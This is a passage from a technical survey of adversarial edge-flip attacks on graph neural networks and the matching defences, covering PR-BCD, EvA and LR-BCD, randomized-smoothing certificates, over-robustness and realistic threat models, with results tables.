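The matrix $H$ measures how similar the $N$ nodes are once each has combined its features with those of its neighbours, and $y$ holds their labels as numbers. The value computed from $H$ and $y$ is high when similar nodes have different labels. Since most labels are unknown, KCES groups the nodes by their features and uses the groups as labels. An edge's score is the absolute change in this value from removing that edge. KCES then deletes the highest-scoring edges, using a validation set to choose how many.

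Jia and colleagues motivate the method with an upper bound on the test error that contains this quantity. But the score ignores whether removing an edge raises or lowers the complexity, so a useful edge can also score highly. The higher an edge's score, the looser their bound for the graph without that edge. The support for deleting high-scoring edges is therefore experimental, since Metattack tended to produce such edges in their tests.

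On the arXiv graph, Jia and colleagues applied PR-BCD with a relative budget of 0.1 before training. KCES reached 58.6% accuracy, down from 69.3% without an attack. The nine other models that fitted in memory scored between 37% and 54%. This shows that KCES can remove many of the edges that PR-BCD adds when the attacker does not expect pruning. The paper describes no attack that accounts for the pruning. An attacker who expected it could look for harmful edges with low scores, much as earlier attackers found pairs that Jaccard-GCN lets through.

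Their other results give reason for caution, because a defence can do well in this kind of test and still have very little robustness. SVD-GCN kept 82.8% accuracy on PubMed after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, close to its 84.5% without an attack. The same defence had collapsed on Cora ML under an adaptive attack with a budget of 2%.

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in November, adds nodes to the graph instead of removing edges. It trains a diffusion model, which learns to generate data by reversing the gradual addition of noise, to create extra labelled nodes with edges to existing ones. A filter inside the generator is designed to ignore suspicious edges so that the new nodes do not reproduce the attack. An existing classifier then trains on the enlarged graph, which still contains the attacked edges.

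Wang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on four small networks. Their attacker knew the generator and the classifier, a robust GNN called SG-GSR, and could also change edges of the added nodes. The table shows the percentage accuracy of SG-GSR alone and the percentage points that RGDM added, under attacks with the budget of a 25% Metattack. In the last two columns, the attacker also differentiated through the edge filter.

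| Network | SG-GSR alone | Gain with RGDM | SG-GSR alone, through filter | Gain with RGDM, through filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 74.8 | 3.0 | 74.5 | 2.4 |
| Citeseer | 69.5 | 3.9 | 69.2 | 3.2 |
| Polblogs | 84.7 | 2.9 | 84.4 | 2.2 |
| PubMed | 84.9 | 2.3 | 84.6 | 1.7 |

RGDM still led by 1.7 to 3.2 points when the attacker took the filter into account. This improvement is small, but it is more credible than a larger gain against transferred flips. Wang and colleagues caution that these tests do not show that RGDM is immune to every adaptive attack.

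The experiments on arXiv and Reddit used only an improved version of DICE, with a budget of 20%. DICE does much less damage than gradient attacks even to undefended models, and it doesn't use any information about the defence. Under this attack, the edge filter raised accuracy by 0.87 points on arXiv and 0.99 on Reddit, which suggests that it helps a little against random edge changes that mix the classes.

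Training RGDM's autoencoder on arXiv takes about seven and a half hours on one A100 graphics card. A full adaptive attack that retrained it for each of 100 steps would therefore take about a month.

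## How far the search falls short of the worst attack

Even an attack tailored to one model finds only some of the harmful edge flips, so its result limits the model's robustness from one side only:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the worst attack} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the attack found}$$

A successful attack is conclusive because anyone can run the model on the altered graph, but an unsuccessful one proves much less. On Products, Geisler and colleagues changed about 2% of the edges and lowered a GCN's accuracy to below 60%, roughly the level of a classifier that ignores the edges. A better search could not make that GCN look more robust.

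Results in the paper that introduced PR-BCD show that it does not always find the worst attack. The table gives a GCN's accuracy at a relative budget of 0.1.

| Network | No attack | GR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 0.827 | 0.622 | 0.645 |
| PubMed | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.620 |
| arXiv | 0.706 | 0.292 | 0.235 |
| Products | 0.751 | 0.538 | 0.465 |

GR-BCD did more damage on the two small networks and PR-BCD on the two large ones. For PR-BCD's result to be close to the worst case, four things would have to be roughly true:

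1. The gradient for an edge predicts the effect of flipping it completely.
2. The effects of several flips add up.
3. Damage done with fractional edges survives when the edges become whole.
4. The random blocks contain enough of the flips that matter.

### The gradient and the whole flip

For a change of size $\delta$ in one edge weight, Taylor's theorem gives the new loss in terms of the gradient $\mathcal{L}'$:

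$$\mathcal{L}(A_{uv} + \delta) = \mathcal{L}(A_{uv}) + \delta\, \mathcal{L}' + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 \mathcal{L}'' + \dots$$

The later terms are negligible when $\delta$ is small, but flipping an edge sets $\delta$ to $1$ or $-1$. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses this argument to show that flipping the edge with the largest gradient may not increase the loss.

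Suppose a node averages its own value of 1 with a neighbour's value of 1, and the model classifies it correctly as long as the average is positive. A new neighbour with value −1.5 and edge weight $w$ changes the average to $(2 - 1.5w)/(2 + w)$. The slope at $w = 0$ is −1.25, so a linear estimate based on the gradient is that adding the edge ($w = 1$) lowers the average to −0.25 and the node is misclassified. The true average is 0.17, so the node is still classified correctly.

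In such an averaging layer, the gradient overestimates the effect of adding an input to a node with $d$ inputs by a factor of $(d+1)/d$, and gives only $(d-1)/d$ of the true effect of deleting one. With two inputs, an addition looks 1.5 times as effective as it is and a deletion half as effective. A GCN uses different edge weights, so the exact factors differ, but its error should also be largest at nodes with few neighbours.

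*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) reduces this error by averaging the slope at several weights between 0 and 1. In the example, the slopes at 0, 0.5 and 1 average −0.87, close to the true change of −0.83. This takes several passes through the model, so the method does it only for edges shortlisted using ordinary gradients.

PR-BCD gets some of the same benefit because it recomputes the gradient as a flip's probability rises. But if a pair's slope near zero is misleadingly small, its probability never rises enough for this to help. How much this matters depends on the model. Geisler and colleagues concluded from GR-BCD's strong results on the plain GCN that the gradient on the clean graph is an excellent guide for that model. But when they directly attacked GDC, a model that replaces the edges with PageRank scores, accuracy was 0.703 under GR-BCD and 0.645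 under PR-BCD.

### Flips that work only together

GNN layers usually replace negative numbers with zero, so the gradient can be zero for edges that do harm only in combination. Suppose a hidden unit computes $\max(0, x)$ with $x = -1$, and the attacker wants to raise its output. Two new edges would each raise $x$ by 0.8. Either edge alone leaves the output at 0, but together they raise it to 0.6. The gradient is zero for both edges, so PR-BCD would drop them.

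Akhondzadeh and colleagues found many pairs of interacting flips in random tests on Cora ML, and also measured how these interactions affect attacks on single nodes. PR-BCD did better than their gradient-free attack, EvA, when only one flip was allowed, but EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips, PR-BCD failed to change the prediction for 16 of the Cora ML nodes, while EvA failed for only two.

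Fractional edges introduce a further error. Every ordinary graph within the budget is also a fractional graph whose flip probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the highest loss over all fractional graphs is an upper limit on the loss from any real attack. But the search may stop at a local optimum, and the loss there is not an upper limit. Rounding the flip probabilities to 0 or 1 at the end can then reduce the damage.

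### Searching with lists of flips

EvA avoids gradients and fractional edges altogether. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Each candidate is a list of $\Delta$ node pairs to flip, so memory grows with the budget times the number of candidates. One round works as follows:

1. Apply each list to the graph, run the model and measure its accuracy on the target nodes.
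2. Draw two lists at random and choose the one that leaves the lower accuracy as a parent. Repeat this to find more parents.
3. Build each new list from segments of two parents.
4. Replace each flip in the new lists with another one with a probability of 1%.

In the chain A–B–C–D–E, one parent might be (A–D, B–E) and the other (A–E, C–D). Combining the first flip from the first parent with the second flip from the second parent gives (A–D, C–D), which adds the citation A–D and deletes C–D. Akhondzadeh and colleagues usually kept 1,024 lists and ran 500 rounds.

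They also required each replacement flip to have at least one end at a target node that the model still classified correctly, so that the attack stopped using flips on nodes that were already misclassified. This targeted mutation helped, but the choice of objective helped much more. On Cora ML at a relative budget of 0.1, a plain genetic search that maximised cross-entropy left a GCN with 76.9% accuracy. Targeted mutation alone reduced this to 68.8%, minimising accuracy directly reduced it to 48.3%, and the two together reduced it to 42.0%.

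PR-BCD left accuracy at 58.5% in the same test, so a genetic search with the wrong objective was far weaker than the gradient attack. EvA did nearly as well with the tanh margin, the loss PR-BCD uses, as it did with accuracy as its objective. Akhondzadeh and colleagues infer that the loss explains only part of EvA's lead, and suggest that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima.

### The size of the gap

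The EvA paper reports that its attack lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack, averaged over its experiments. This means percentage points, since the paper's tables list accuracies in percent. The table here shows some of the results at a relative budget of 0.1. GPRGNN is a GNN that learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance.

| Model and network | After PR-BCD | After EvA |
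|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora ML | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 74.3 | 58.3 |
| GCN, PubMed | 55.5 | 42.9 |
| GAT, PubMed | 49.9 | 33.6 |
| GPRGNN, PubMed | 56.2 | 51.5 |
| GCN trained on PR-BCD attacks, Cora ML | 64.1 | 49.1 |

The gap between EvA and PR-BCD depends on the budget, which is set as a fraction of the edges that touch a test node. On Cora ML, the gap was 1.6 percentage points at a budget of 0.01, 16.5 at 0.1 and 11.8 at 0.2. With 10% of the papers in the graph as targets, a budget of 0.1 allows about 152 edge flips for 281 papers, or 0.54 per target, compared with about 0.32 in Geisler and colleagues' experiments. With those flips, EvA caused about 110 new errors and PR-BCD about 63.

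The gap nearly disappeared in some tests. On a network of computer products sold by Amazon, EvA led by less than two points at a relative budget of 0.1. The main results also come from inductive tests, where the test papers are left out of the training graph. When they were included, the three attacks ended within about two points of one another on Cora ML at relative budgets of 0.15 and 0.2. One possible reason is that the model had partly memorised its predictions, which would limit every attack. The average gap of 11 points does not apply to the older results for PR-BCD, because most of them come from experiments that included the test papers in the training graph.

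EvA's results are upper bounds too. Its attacks kept improving with more candidates and more rounds, so the worst attack is probably stronger still.

### Larger blocks or smaller problems

On PubMed, Akhondzadeh and colleagues increased PR-BCD's block size from 500 to 4 million pairs, but this did not noticeably improve the attack, and neither did running more epochs. On arXiv, PR-BCD was still far behind with a block of 10 million pairs, the largest that fitted in memory. These results suggest that PR-BCD is not weak mainly because its random blocks miss good candidates.

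Dividing the targets into groups helped both PR-BCD and EvA. On the arXiv graph, Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the test papers into 98 groups of about 500 and gave each group a share of the budget in proportion to its edges. They attacked the groups in turn, starting each attack from the graph left by the previous one. With division, PR-BCD was still weaker than EvA. The table shows how much EvA gained, with accuracy in percent. The GCN's accuracy before the attacks was 70.5%.

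| Relative budget | EvA, all targets at once | EvA, divided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66.9 | 61.1 |
| 0.02 | 66.8 | 56.3 |
| 0.05 | 65.2 | 51.6 |
| 0.10 | 63.5 | 47.6 |

Without division, EvA could barely use a larger budget. PR-BCD without division even beat it at a budget of 0.01, leaving 66.3%.

The reason division helps PR-BCD is less obvious. Each block is drawn from the whole network, so it contains the same number of possible partners for each target whether the attack has 500 targets or 49,000. Dividing the targets therefore doesn't give each one more candidates per run. Division probably helps because finding a few hundred flips is easier than finding tens of thousands that all compete for one budget. However, some of the gain may come from more computation, since 98 runs of 500 epochs add up to 49,000 epochs, and Geisler and colleagues had found that extra epochs help on larger networks.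 The arXiv comparison did not test this, because it varied the block size and not the number of epochs.

Comparing results across papers also suggests caution about the arXiv figures. With a budget of about 58,000 flips, Geisler and colleagues' PR-BCD reduced their GCN's accuracy to 35.1%. EvA reduced accuracy only to 47.6% with its largest budget in the table, which would also be about 58,000 flips if test papers have the usual number of citations. However, Geisler and colleagues used a three-layer GCN, which lets each flip affect more papers, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe a two-layer model. The choice of model and training set-up can evidently matter as much as the choice of search.

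### What the stronger search costs

With 1,024 lists and 500 rounds, EvA evaluates the altered graph 512,000 times. PR-BCD needs about 500 epochs, each with a forward and a backward pass. On a small network, these counts exaggerate PR-BCD's advantage, because the block of candidates makes each of its passes much larger. Cora ML has about 16,000 edge entries, and a block of 500,000 pairs adds about a million. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, EvA processes only about five times as many edge entries as PR-BCD on Cora ML.

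The ratio grows with the size of the network. On Products, the block adds less than a fifth to the 124 million existing entries, so EvA would do almost 300 times as much work with the same settings. Storing its 1,024 lists of 6.2 million flips each would also take about 51 GB at 8 bytes per flip. EvA can process several altered graphs together as one large graph, which saves time but takes more memory.

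On PubMed, EvA and PR-BCD performed about equally well when limited to less than a minute. With more time or memory, EvA kept improving, while PR-BCD stayed about the same. PR-BCD is therefore the less compute-intensive choice for a quick test, a single flip against one target, adversarial training or a very large network. EvA is the better choice for a final evaluation on a small or medium-sized network, or when a defence blocks the gradient. It needs only the model's outputs, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker often could not make as many queries as it needs.

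PR-BCD remained a standard attack in 2026, when Ngo and colleagues and *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* used it. On payment networks, its lead over random redirection was largest for long cycles of payments, which random changes rarely hit. The gradient therefore helps, but comparing the attack with a random baseline doesn't show how much damage the search missed. *PEANUT* (2026) needs neither gradients nor a surrogate model, but it adds new nodes instead of flipping edges between existing ones, so its results don't tighten the bound for edge flips.

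### Guarantees from random graphs

A robustness certificate bounds the damage from the other side, by proving that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, developed one that works for any GNN. It uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many random variations of the graph and takes a majority vote:

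$$g(A) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(\phi(A)) = c\big]$$

Here $f$ is the original GNN, $g$ is the smoothed model, and $\phi$ deletes each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adds each absent one with probability $p_+$.

Earlier methods used one probability for both additions and deletions, which does not suit a sparse graph. Flipping every entry with a probability of 0.01 would give each paper in Cora ML about 28 random citations, compared with about six real ones. With separate probabilities, $p_+$ can be far smaller than $p_-$. In one experiment, Bojchevski and colleagues used $p_- = 0.4$ and $p_+ = 0.00002$ for the edges, which on their version of Cora ML deletes about 3,400 of 8,416 citations and adds about 90.

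The guarantee is easiest to see for deletions with $p_+ = 0$. Suppose the attacker deletes $r$ edges. Among the random variations of the original graph, a share $p_-^r$ already lacks all of those edges, and in these the attack makes no difference. If a share $p$ of all variations votes for class $c$, the worst case is that every opposing vote falls among them. After the attack, the share of votes for $c$ is therefore at least

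$$1 - \frac{1 - p}{p_-^{\,r}}$$

The prediction is safe if this exceeds one half. With $p_- = 0.4$, the class needs more than 80% of the votes to withstand any one deletion, more than 92% to withstand any two, and more than 96.8% to withstand any three.

In the general case, the certificate divides the possible random graphs into groups according to how many of the attacked pairs the noise has flipped. Bojchevski and colleagues' method needs only one more group than the number of attacked pairs, whatever the size of the graph, while an earlier certificate needed up to about $n^4$ groups. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) still called such certificates the state of the art for GNNs, and extended them to attacks in which additions and deletions are weighted differently.

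### Why additions are hard to certify

Random variations of the original graph almost never contain the edge an attacker adds, so the votes on them provide little evidence of its effect. After the attack, smoothing deletes the new edge in only 40% of the variations if $p_- = 0.4$, and the model could assign nearly all of the other 60% to the wrong class. To certify one addition, the correct class's vote share on the original graph must exceed $1 - \tfrac{5}{6}p_+$, or about 99.998% with $p_+ = 0.00002$. Raising $p_-$ to 0.6 lowers this requirement to about 83%, but the model must then classify with only 40% of the real citations.

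Computing the exact vote share would require checking every possible graph, so Bojchevski and colleagues estimate it from a million samples. Each guarantee holds with 99% confidence. One pass classifies all nodes in a sampled graph, but a million passes at one second each would still take almost 12 days.

The problem is also worse on larger graphs. The same $p_+$ that adds 90 citations to Cora ML would add about 60 million edges to Products, roughly doubling its edge count. Keeping the random additions at about 1% of the edges would require lowering $p_+$ a hundredfold. With $p_- = 0.4$, certifying one addition would then take about 30 million unanimous samples instead of 300,000. Geisler and colleagues suspected that even this method might be too slow for their large networks because of the number of passes.

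### A wide range between the bounds

Geisler and colleagues also certified a smoothed GCN on Cora ML. Their score adds up the shares of papers certified against one flip, two flips and so on. It was 4.41 for deletions but 0.21 for additions, so at most 21% of the papers had a guarantee against even one new edge. The Soft Median raised the score for additions to 0.66.

One flip is enough to change 22.9% of a plain GCN's predictions on this network, so at most about 77% can withstand any single flip. The gap between 21% and 77% represents a large group of papers for which neither the certificate nor the attack gives an answer. The comparison is only approximate because the certificate applies to the smoothed model and the attack to the plain one. A proper pair of bounds would require attacking the smoothed model.

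The range is even wider for a global attack. On Cora ML, a relative budget of 0.1 allows 798 flips, far more than Bojchevski and colleagues could certify robustness against, which was typically fewer than 100. Certificates for separate nodes therefore give a lower bound of zero on accuracy under the worst attack, and GR-BCD's result gives an upper bound of 62%.

Separate certificates are too pessimistic because they let the attacker choose a different altered graph for every node. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) requires one altered graph for all nodes and accounts for which nodes each change can reach. Suppose an attacker may delete two citations, and ten papers can each withstand any one deletion but perhaps not two. Separate certificates then guarantee none of the ten predictions. But if each deletion can affect at most three of the papers, at most three can be affected by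 both, so at least seven predictions are safe.

An attacker can also reduce the number of nodes a defender can certify. Akhondzadeh and colleagues had EvA minimize the share of certified nodes, which would be hard to do with a gradient because that share depends on counting random votes. On Cora ML, with a 5% budget, they pushed the share of nodes that were both correct and certified against three deletions below the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the edges. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so a defender who checked only that would not have noticed the attack.

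## Whether an edge budget describes a realistic attack

Both attacks and certificates need a definition of what the attacker may do. In most of the experiments so far, the only limit is a global budget of $\Delta$ edge flips anywhere in the graph. In a graph of 10,000 edges, a relative budget of 0.01 allows 100 flips. The attacker may use all of them on one node with three neighbours, deleting its three edges and adding 97 others.

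The tanh margin discourages such waste, but a global attack still often changes a node's surroundings completely. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) ran PR-BCD on Cora ML with relative budgets of 0.1 and 0.25. Many of the successfully attacked nodes, and most by their account, had more flips than original neighbours. Most papers in Cora ML have fewer than three neighbours, so this takes few flips.

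A percentage budget can also mislead, because the number of flips it allows depends on how edges are counted. Gosch and colleagues say that 5% of Cora ML's edges is 798 flips, but this counts every edge twice. Counting each edge once gives 399. In their experiments, they use a third rule, which sets the budget to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of half the target nodes' total degree. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this allows about 80 flips for 281 test papers.

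### A limit for each node

Gosch and colleagues add a local limit to the global budget. At a node with $d_u$ neighbours, the attacker may flip at most

$$\Delta_u = \lfloor d_u / 2 \rfloor$$

edges, or half the degree rounded down. On arXiv they use a quarter of the degree. The node with three neighbours can then gain or lose one edge instead of 100. The attacker cannot flip any edge of a node with one neighbour, because each flip counts towards the limits of both its ends.

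Attacks on single nodes already had such limits, but global attacks did not. To enforce them, Gosch and colleagues changed the projection step of PR-BCD and called the result LR-BCD, for locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent. PR-BCD meets its budget by subtracting the same number from every flip probability. This no longer works when every node has its own limit, and finding the closest permissible set of probabilities is a hard problem. LR-BCD instead tries to keep the most valuable flips that fit:

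$$\max_{C \in [0,1]^{n \times n}} \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i,j} \bar S_{ij}\, C_{ij} \le \Delta \;\;\text{and}\;\; \sum_j \bar S_{ij}\, C_{ij} \le \Delta_i \;\text{ for every node } i$$

Here $S$ holds the values after the gradient step, $\bar S$ holds the same values clipped to $[0, 1]$, and $C$ gives the share of each value to keep. This is a knapsack problem, which LR-BCD solves approximately by going through the pairs from the highest value to the lowest. It keeps a pair if the global budget and the limits of both nodes have enough left, and otherwise sets the pair to zero.

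Suppose the global budget is two flips, nodes A and C may have one flip each, and B and D may have two each. After the gradient step, the pairs A–B, A–D, C–D and B–D have the values 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. LR-BCD keeps A–B, which leaves only 0.1 of A's limit, so it sets A–D to zero. The other two pairs fit within the limits, so the final values are 0.9, 0, 0.5 and 0.4. PR-BCD would subtract 0.1 from all four values, leaving A with 1.3 expected flips, which exceeds its limit of one.

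At the end, LR-BCD runs the same procedure once more and counts every pair as a whole flip. In the example, it flips A–B and C–D. LR-BCD's time and memory grow as PR-BCD's do, as long as the block has at least as many pairs as the graph has nodes.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of a GCN that had not seen the test nodes during training.

| Network | No attack | LR-BCD, ε = 0.1 | PR-BCD, ε = 0.1 | LR-BCD, ε = 0.25 | PR-BCD, ε = 0.25 |
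|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 82.5 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 38.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 | 20.1 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 6.9 |

LR-BCD caused between 73% and 93% of the accuracy loss that PR-BCD caused at the smaller budget, and between 65% and 79% at the larger one. Most of the damage therefore does not depend on rewiring whole neighbourhoods. The greedy projection probably does not weaken the attack much, since LR-BCD without local limits did about as well as PR-BCD on Cora ML.

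Against a GAT on Cora ML with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the locally restricted attack, LR-BCD, even did more damage than PR-BCD, reducing accuracy to 27.1% compared with 33.1%. PR-BCD can make any set of flips that LR-BCD can, so it must have missed stronger attacks. LR-BCD misses some too, since Akhondzadeh and colleagues did more damage with EvA under the same kind of local limit.

### When the right answer changes

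Half the degree is a rule of thumb. A more principled limit would allow only flips that leave a node's true class unchanged. A person can look at an altered picture and see that it still shows a cat, but nobody can inspect a large graph this way. For example, if a social media account drops its old contacts and links to known spammers, someone may have taken it over, and a model that keeps its old prediction may be wrong.

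Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, call this error over-robustness. They compare a model with a reference classifier that gives the best possible answer. If the two agree before the attack, flips that change only the model's answer are adversarial in the usual sense, while flips that change only the reference answer show that the model is over-robust.

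Real networks come without such a reference, so Gosch, Sturm and colleagues generated artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes. Each node gets one of two classes at random, and its 21 features vary around the average for its class. Two nodes of the same class share an edge with a probability of 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with a probability of 0.15%, which imitates the Cora network. Anyone who knows these probabilities can calculate the most likely class of a new node. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for class 1 over class 0 are approximately

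$$r \cdot \left(\frac{0.63}{0.15}\right)^{n_1 - n_0}$$

where $r$ is the odds from the features alone, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of neighbours in each class. Each edge thus changes the odds by a factor of 4.2. A node with three neighbours in class 1 and uninformative features belongs to class 1 with odds of 74 to 1. Three new edges to class 0 make the odds even, and a fourth makes class 0 about four times as likely as class 1.

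The researchers added new nodes and connected each to more and more nodes of the other class. The table shows the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed. The first two columns give the best possible accuracy, in percent, with and without the edges.

| Features only | Features and edges | One flip | Three flips | As many flips as neighbours | Two more than that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
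| 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 76.5 | 93.1 | 6.8 | 38.2 | 49.1 | 92.9 |
| 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

When edges matter for classification, common budgets allow many graphs in which the original prediction is no longer the best one. Limiting the edge changes at each node to half its degree makes such graphs rarer but does not rule them out. The limit also protects nodes with a single neighbour, whose predictions are probably among the easiest to change with one edge flip.

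GNNs often kept their old prediction after the most likely class had changed. Suppose a model withstands five flips at a node, but the most likely class changes at the fourth. Only three of the five flips count as useful robustness, so 40% of the measured robustness is over-robustness. For a GCN on the graphs in the first row of the table, over-robustness was 30.3% when the new neighbours had features similar to the target's, and 11.4% with Nettack, a stronger attack. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

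Adversarial training can make this problem worse. When Gosch, Geisler and colleagues trained a GPRGNN on PR-BCD attacks, it relied almost entirely on each node's own features, while one trained on LR-BCD attacks still used the edges.

The argument is strongest when the new edges reflect a real change, as with the hijacked account. When the edges are forged, the old class remains correct. A fraudster who buys fake links is still a fraudster, and tampering with a citation database does not change a paper's subject. But enough forged edges would mislead even the best classifier, so the resulting errors are poor evidence of a flaw in the GNN.

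It is also unclear how far the percentages apply to real networks, which have more classes and less regular edges. On Cora ML, a GCN's predictions for papers with one neighbour typically withstood more than ten new edges to a wrong class. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues suspect that some of this is over-robustness but cannot confirm it without a reference classifier. Comparisons between models may be less affected. On their artificial graphs, accounting for changes in the true class did not alter the ranking of models under strong attacks, though it could alter the ranking considerably under weak ones.

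### Attacks that a defender might notice

Another definition requires a realistic attack to be hard to detect. Nettack, for example, leaves the degree distribution almost unchanged. But preserving degrees does little to ensure that the classes stay the same. If an attacker replaces the edges $(i,j)$ and $(u,v)$ with $(i,v)$ and $(u,j)$, all four nodes keep their degrees. When $i$ and $j$ belong to one class and $u$ and $v$ to another, both new edges connect nodes of different classes.

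*On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines four statistical tests that compare a graph before and after an attack. Two compare degrees, one compares how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other, and one compares how similar neighbours' features are. On Cora, the researchers used the PGD attack to find four times as many harmful edges as the budget allowed, then added those that changed the test result least. This lowered the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, while reducing the attack's effect by at most two percentage points. None of the tests detected a significant change until the attacker had altered more than 10% of the edges.

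An attack that passes these simple statistical tests is not necessarily hard to detect, because defenders can use better methods. Jo and colleagues trained a GNN to score how likely each edge is to come from an attack, and it beat eleven other methods in 23 of 28 comparisons.

This weakens some recent claims of stealth. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) describes an attack on both edges and texts, and presents a bound on the change in average similarity between neighbours as a formal guarantee of stealth. The bound grows with the number of changes, so it mainly shows that a small attack has a small effect on this one average. *JANUS* (2025) criticises constraints on single properties as too indirect. Its attack adds nodes and is designed to imitate the overall distribution of the original data.

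### What the attacker must know and control

PR-BCD assumes that the attacker has white-box knowledge of the graph, the labels and the model, and can create an edge between any two nodes. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) defends the grey-box assumption for citation networks, where the links, texts and topics are public but the model is private. This is a reasonable account of what the attacker can know, but it does not explain how the attacker would add a citation between two papers that other people have already published.

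In a payment network, a criminal can create edges by sending money but usually cannot see payments between other customers. Bahi notes that real attackers may be unable to rewrite edges freely, so the practical importance of robustness depends on the application.

In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026) describe a more limited attacker. The graph records traffic between computers, and the detector looks for malicious connections. The attacker controls a few machines inside the network and can open new connections from them or bring in new machines, but cannot erase recorded traffic. The attacker also has no access to the training data, the model or its predictions.

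Such an attacker can still do serious damage. Training on altered traffic raised the detector's performance under attack by up to 90 percentage points, so the original detector must have been almost useless in that case.

Other recent work restricts the attacker in different ways. The attack in *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) adds new nodes but leaves existing edges unchanged, which suits a platform where anyone can open an account. *Blackknife* (2026) attacks networks with several types of nodes and matches each edge it deletes at the target with a new edge of the same type, which keeps the target's degree constant. Its attacker sees only part of the structure and gets no feedback from the model during the search.

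*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) gives a general way to express such restrictions. It combines a global budget, local limits and a set of "fragile" node pairs, which are the only pairs the attacker can change. For a payment network, this set could contain every pair that includes an account the criminal controls. PR-BCD could apply the same restriction by drawing its blocks only from those pairs.

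### What a worst-case test can support

The reply of Geisler and colleagues is that a white-box test measures the worst case and need not imitate a real attacker. *AuditVotes* (2025), which develops robustness certificates, likewise assumes a white-box attacker. The same logic covers attackers who can change fewer edges. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of graphs that the test allows and $\mathcal{B}_{\text{real}}$ the set that a real attacker could produce, then

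$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{real}} \subseteq \mathcal{B} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\tilde A \in \mathcal{B}_{\text{real}}} \mathcal{L}(\tilde A) \;\le\; \max_{\tilde A \in \mathcal{B}} \mathcal{L}(\tilde A)$$

A certificate that covers every change in $\mathcal{B}$, the set of changes within the budget, also covers a real attacker who can make only some of them. A failed PR-BCD attack gives no such guarantee. A successful attack disproves the claim that the model is safe against every change within the budget, but it does not prove that a fraudster with a few accounts could cause the same errors.

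Comparisons between models are less certain to hold for a different attacker. On Citeseer with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a GAT was 2.3 percentage points less accurate than a GCN after PR-BCD, but 15.9 points less accurate after LR-BCD. PR-BCD's weak search against the GAT may explain part of this difference, but testing with only the global budget would have made the two models look almost equally robust.

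The reply also depends on the test covering everything a real attacker can do. A test that only flips edges between existing nodes leaves out new accounts, new machines and altered texts. An intrusion detector with a perfect certificate against such flips would still have no guarantee against an attacker who connects a new machine.
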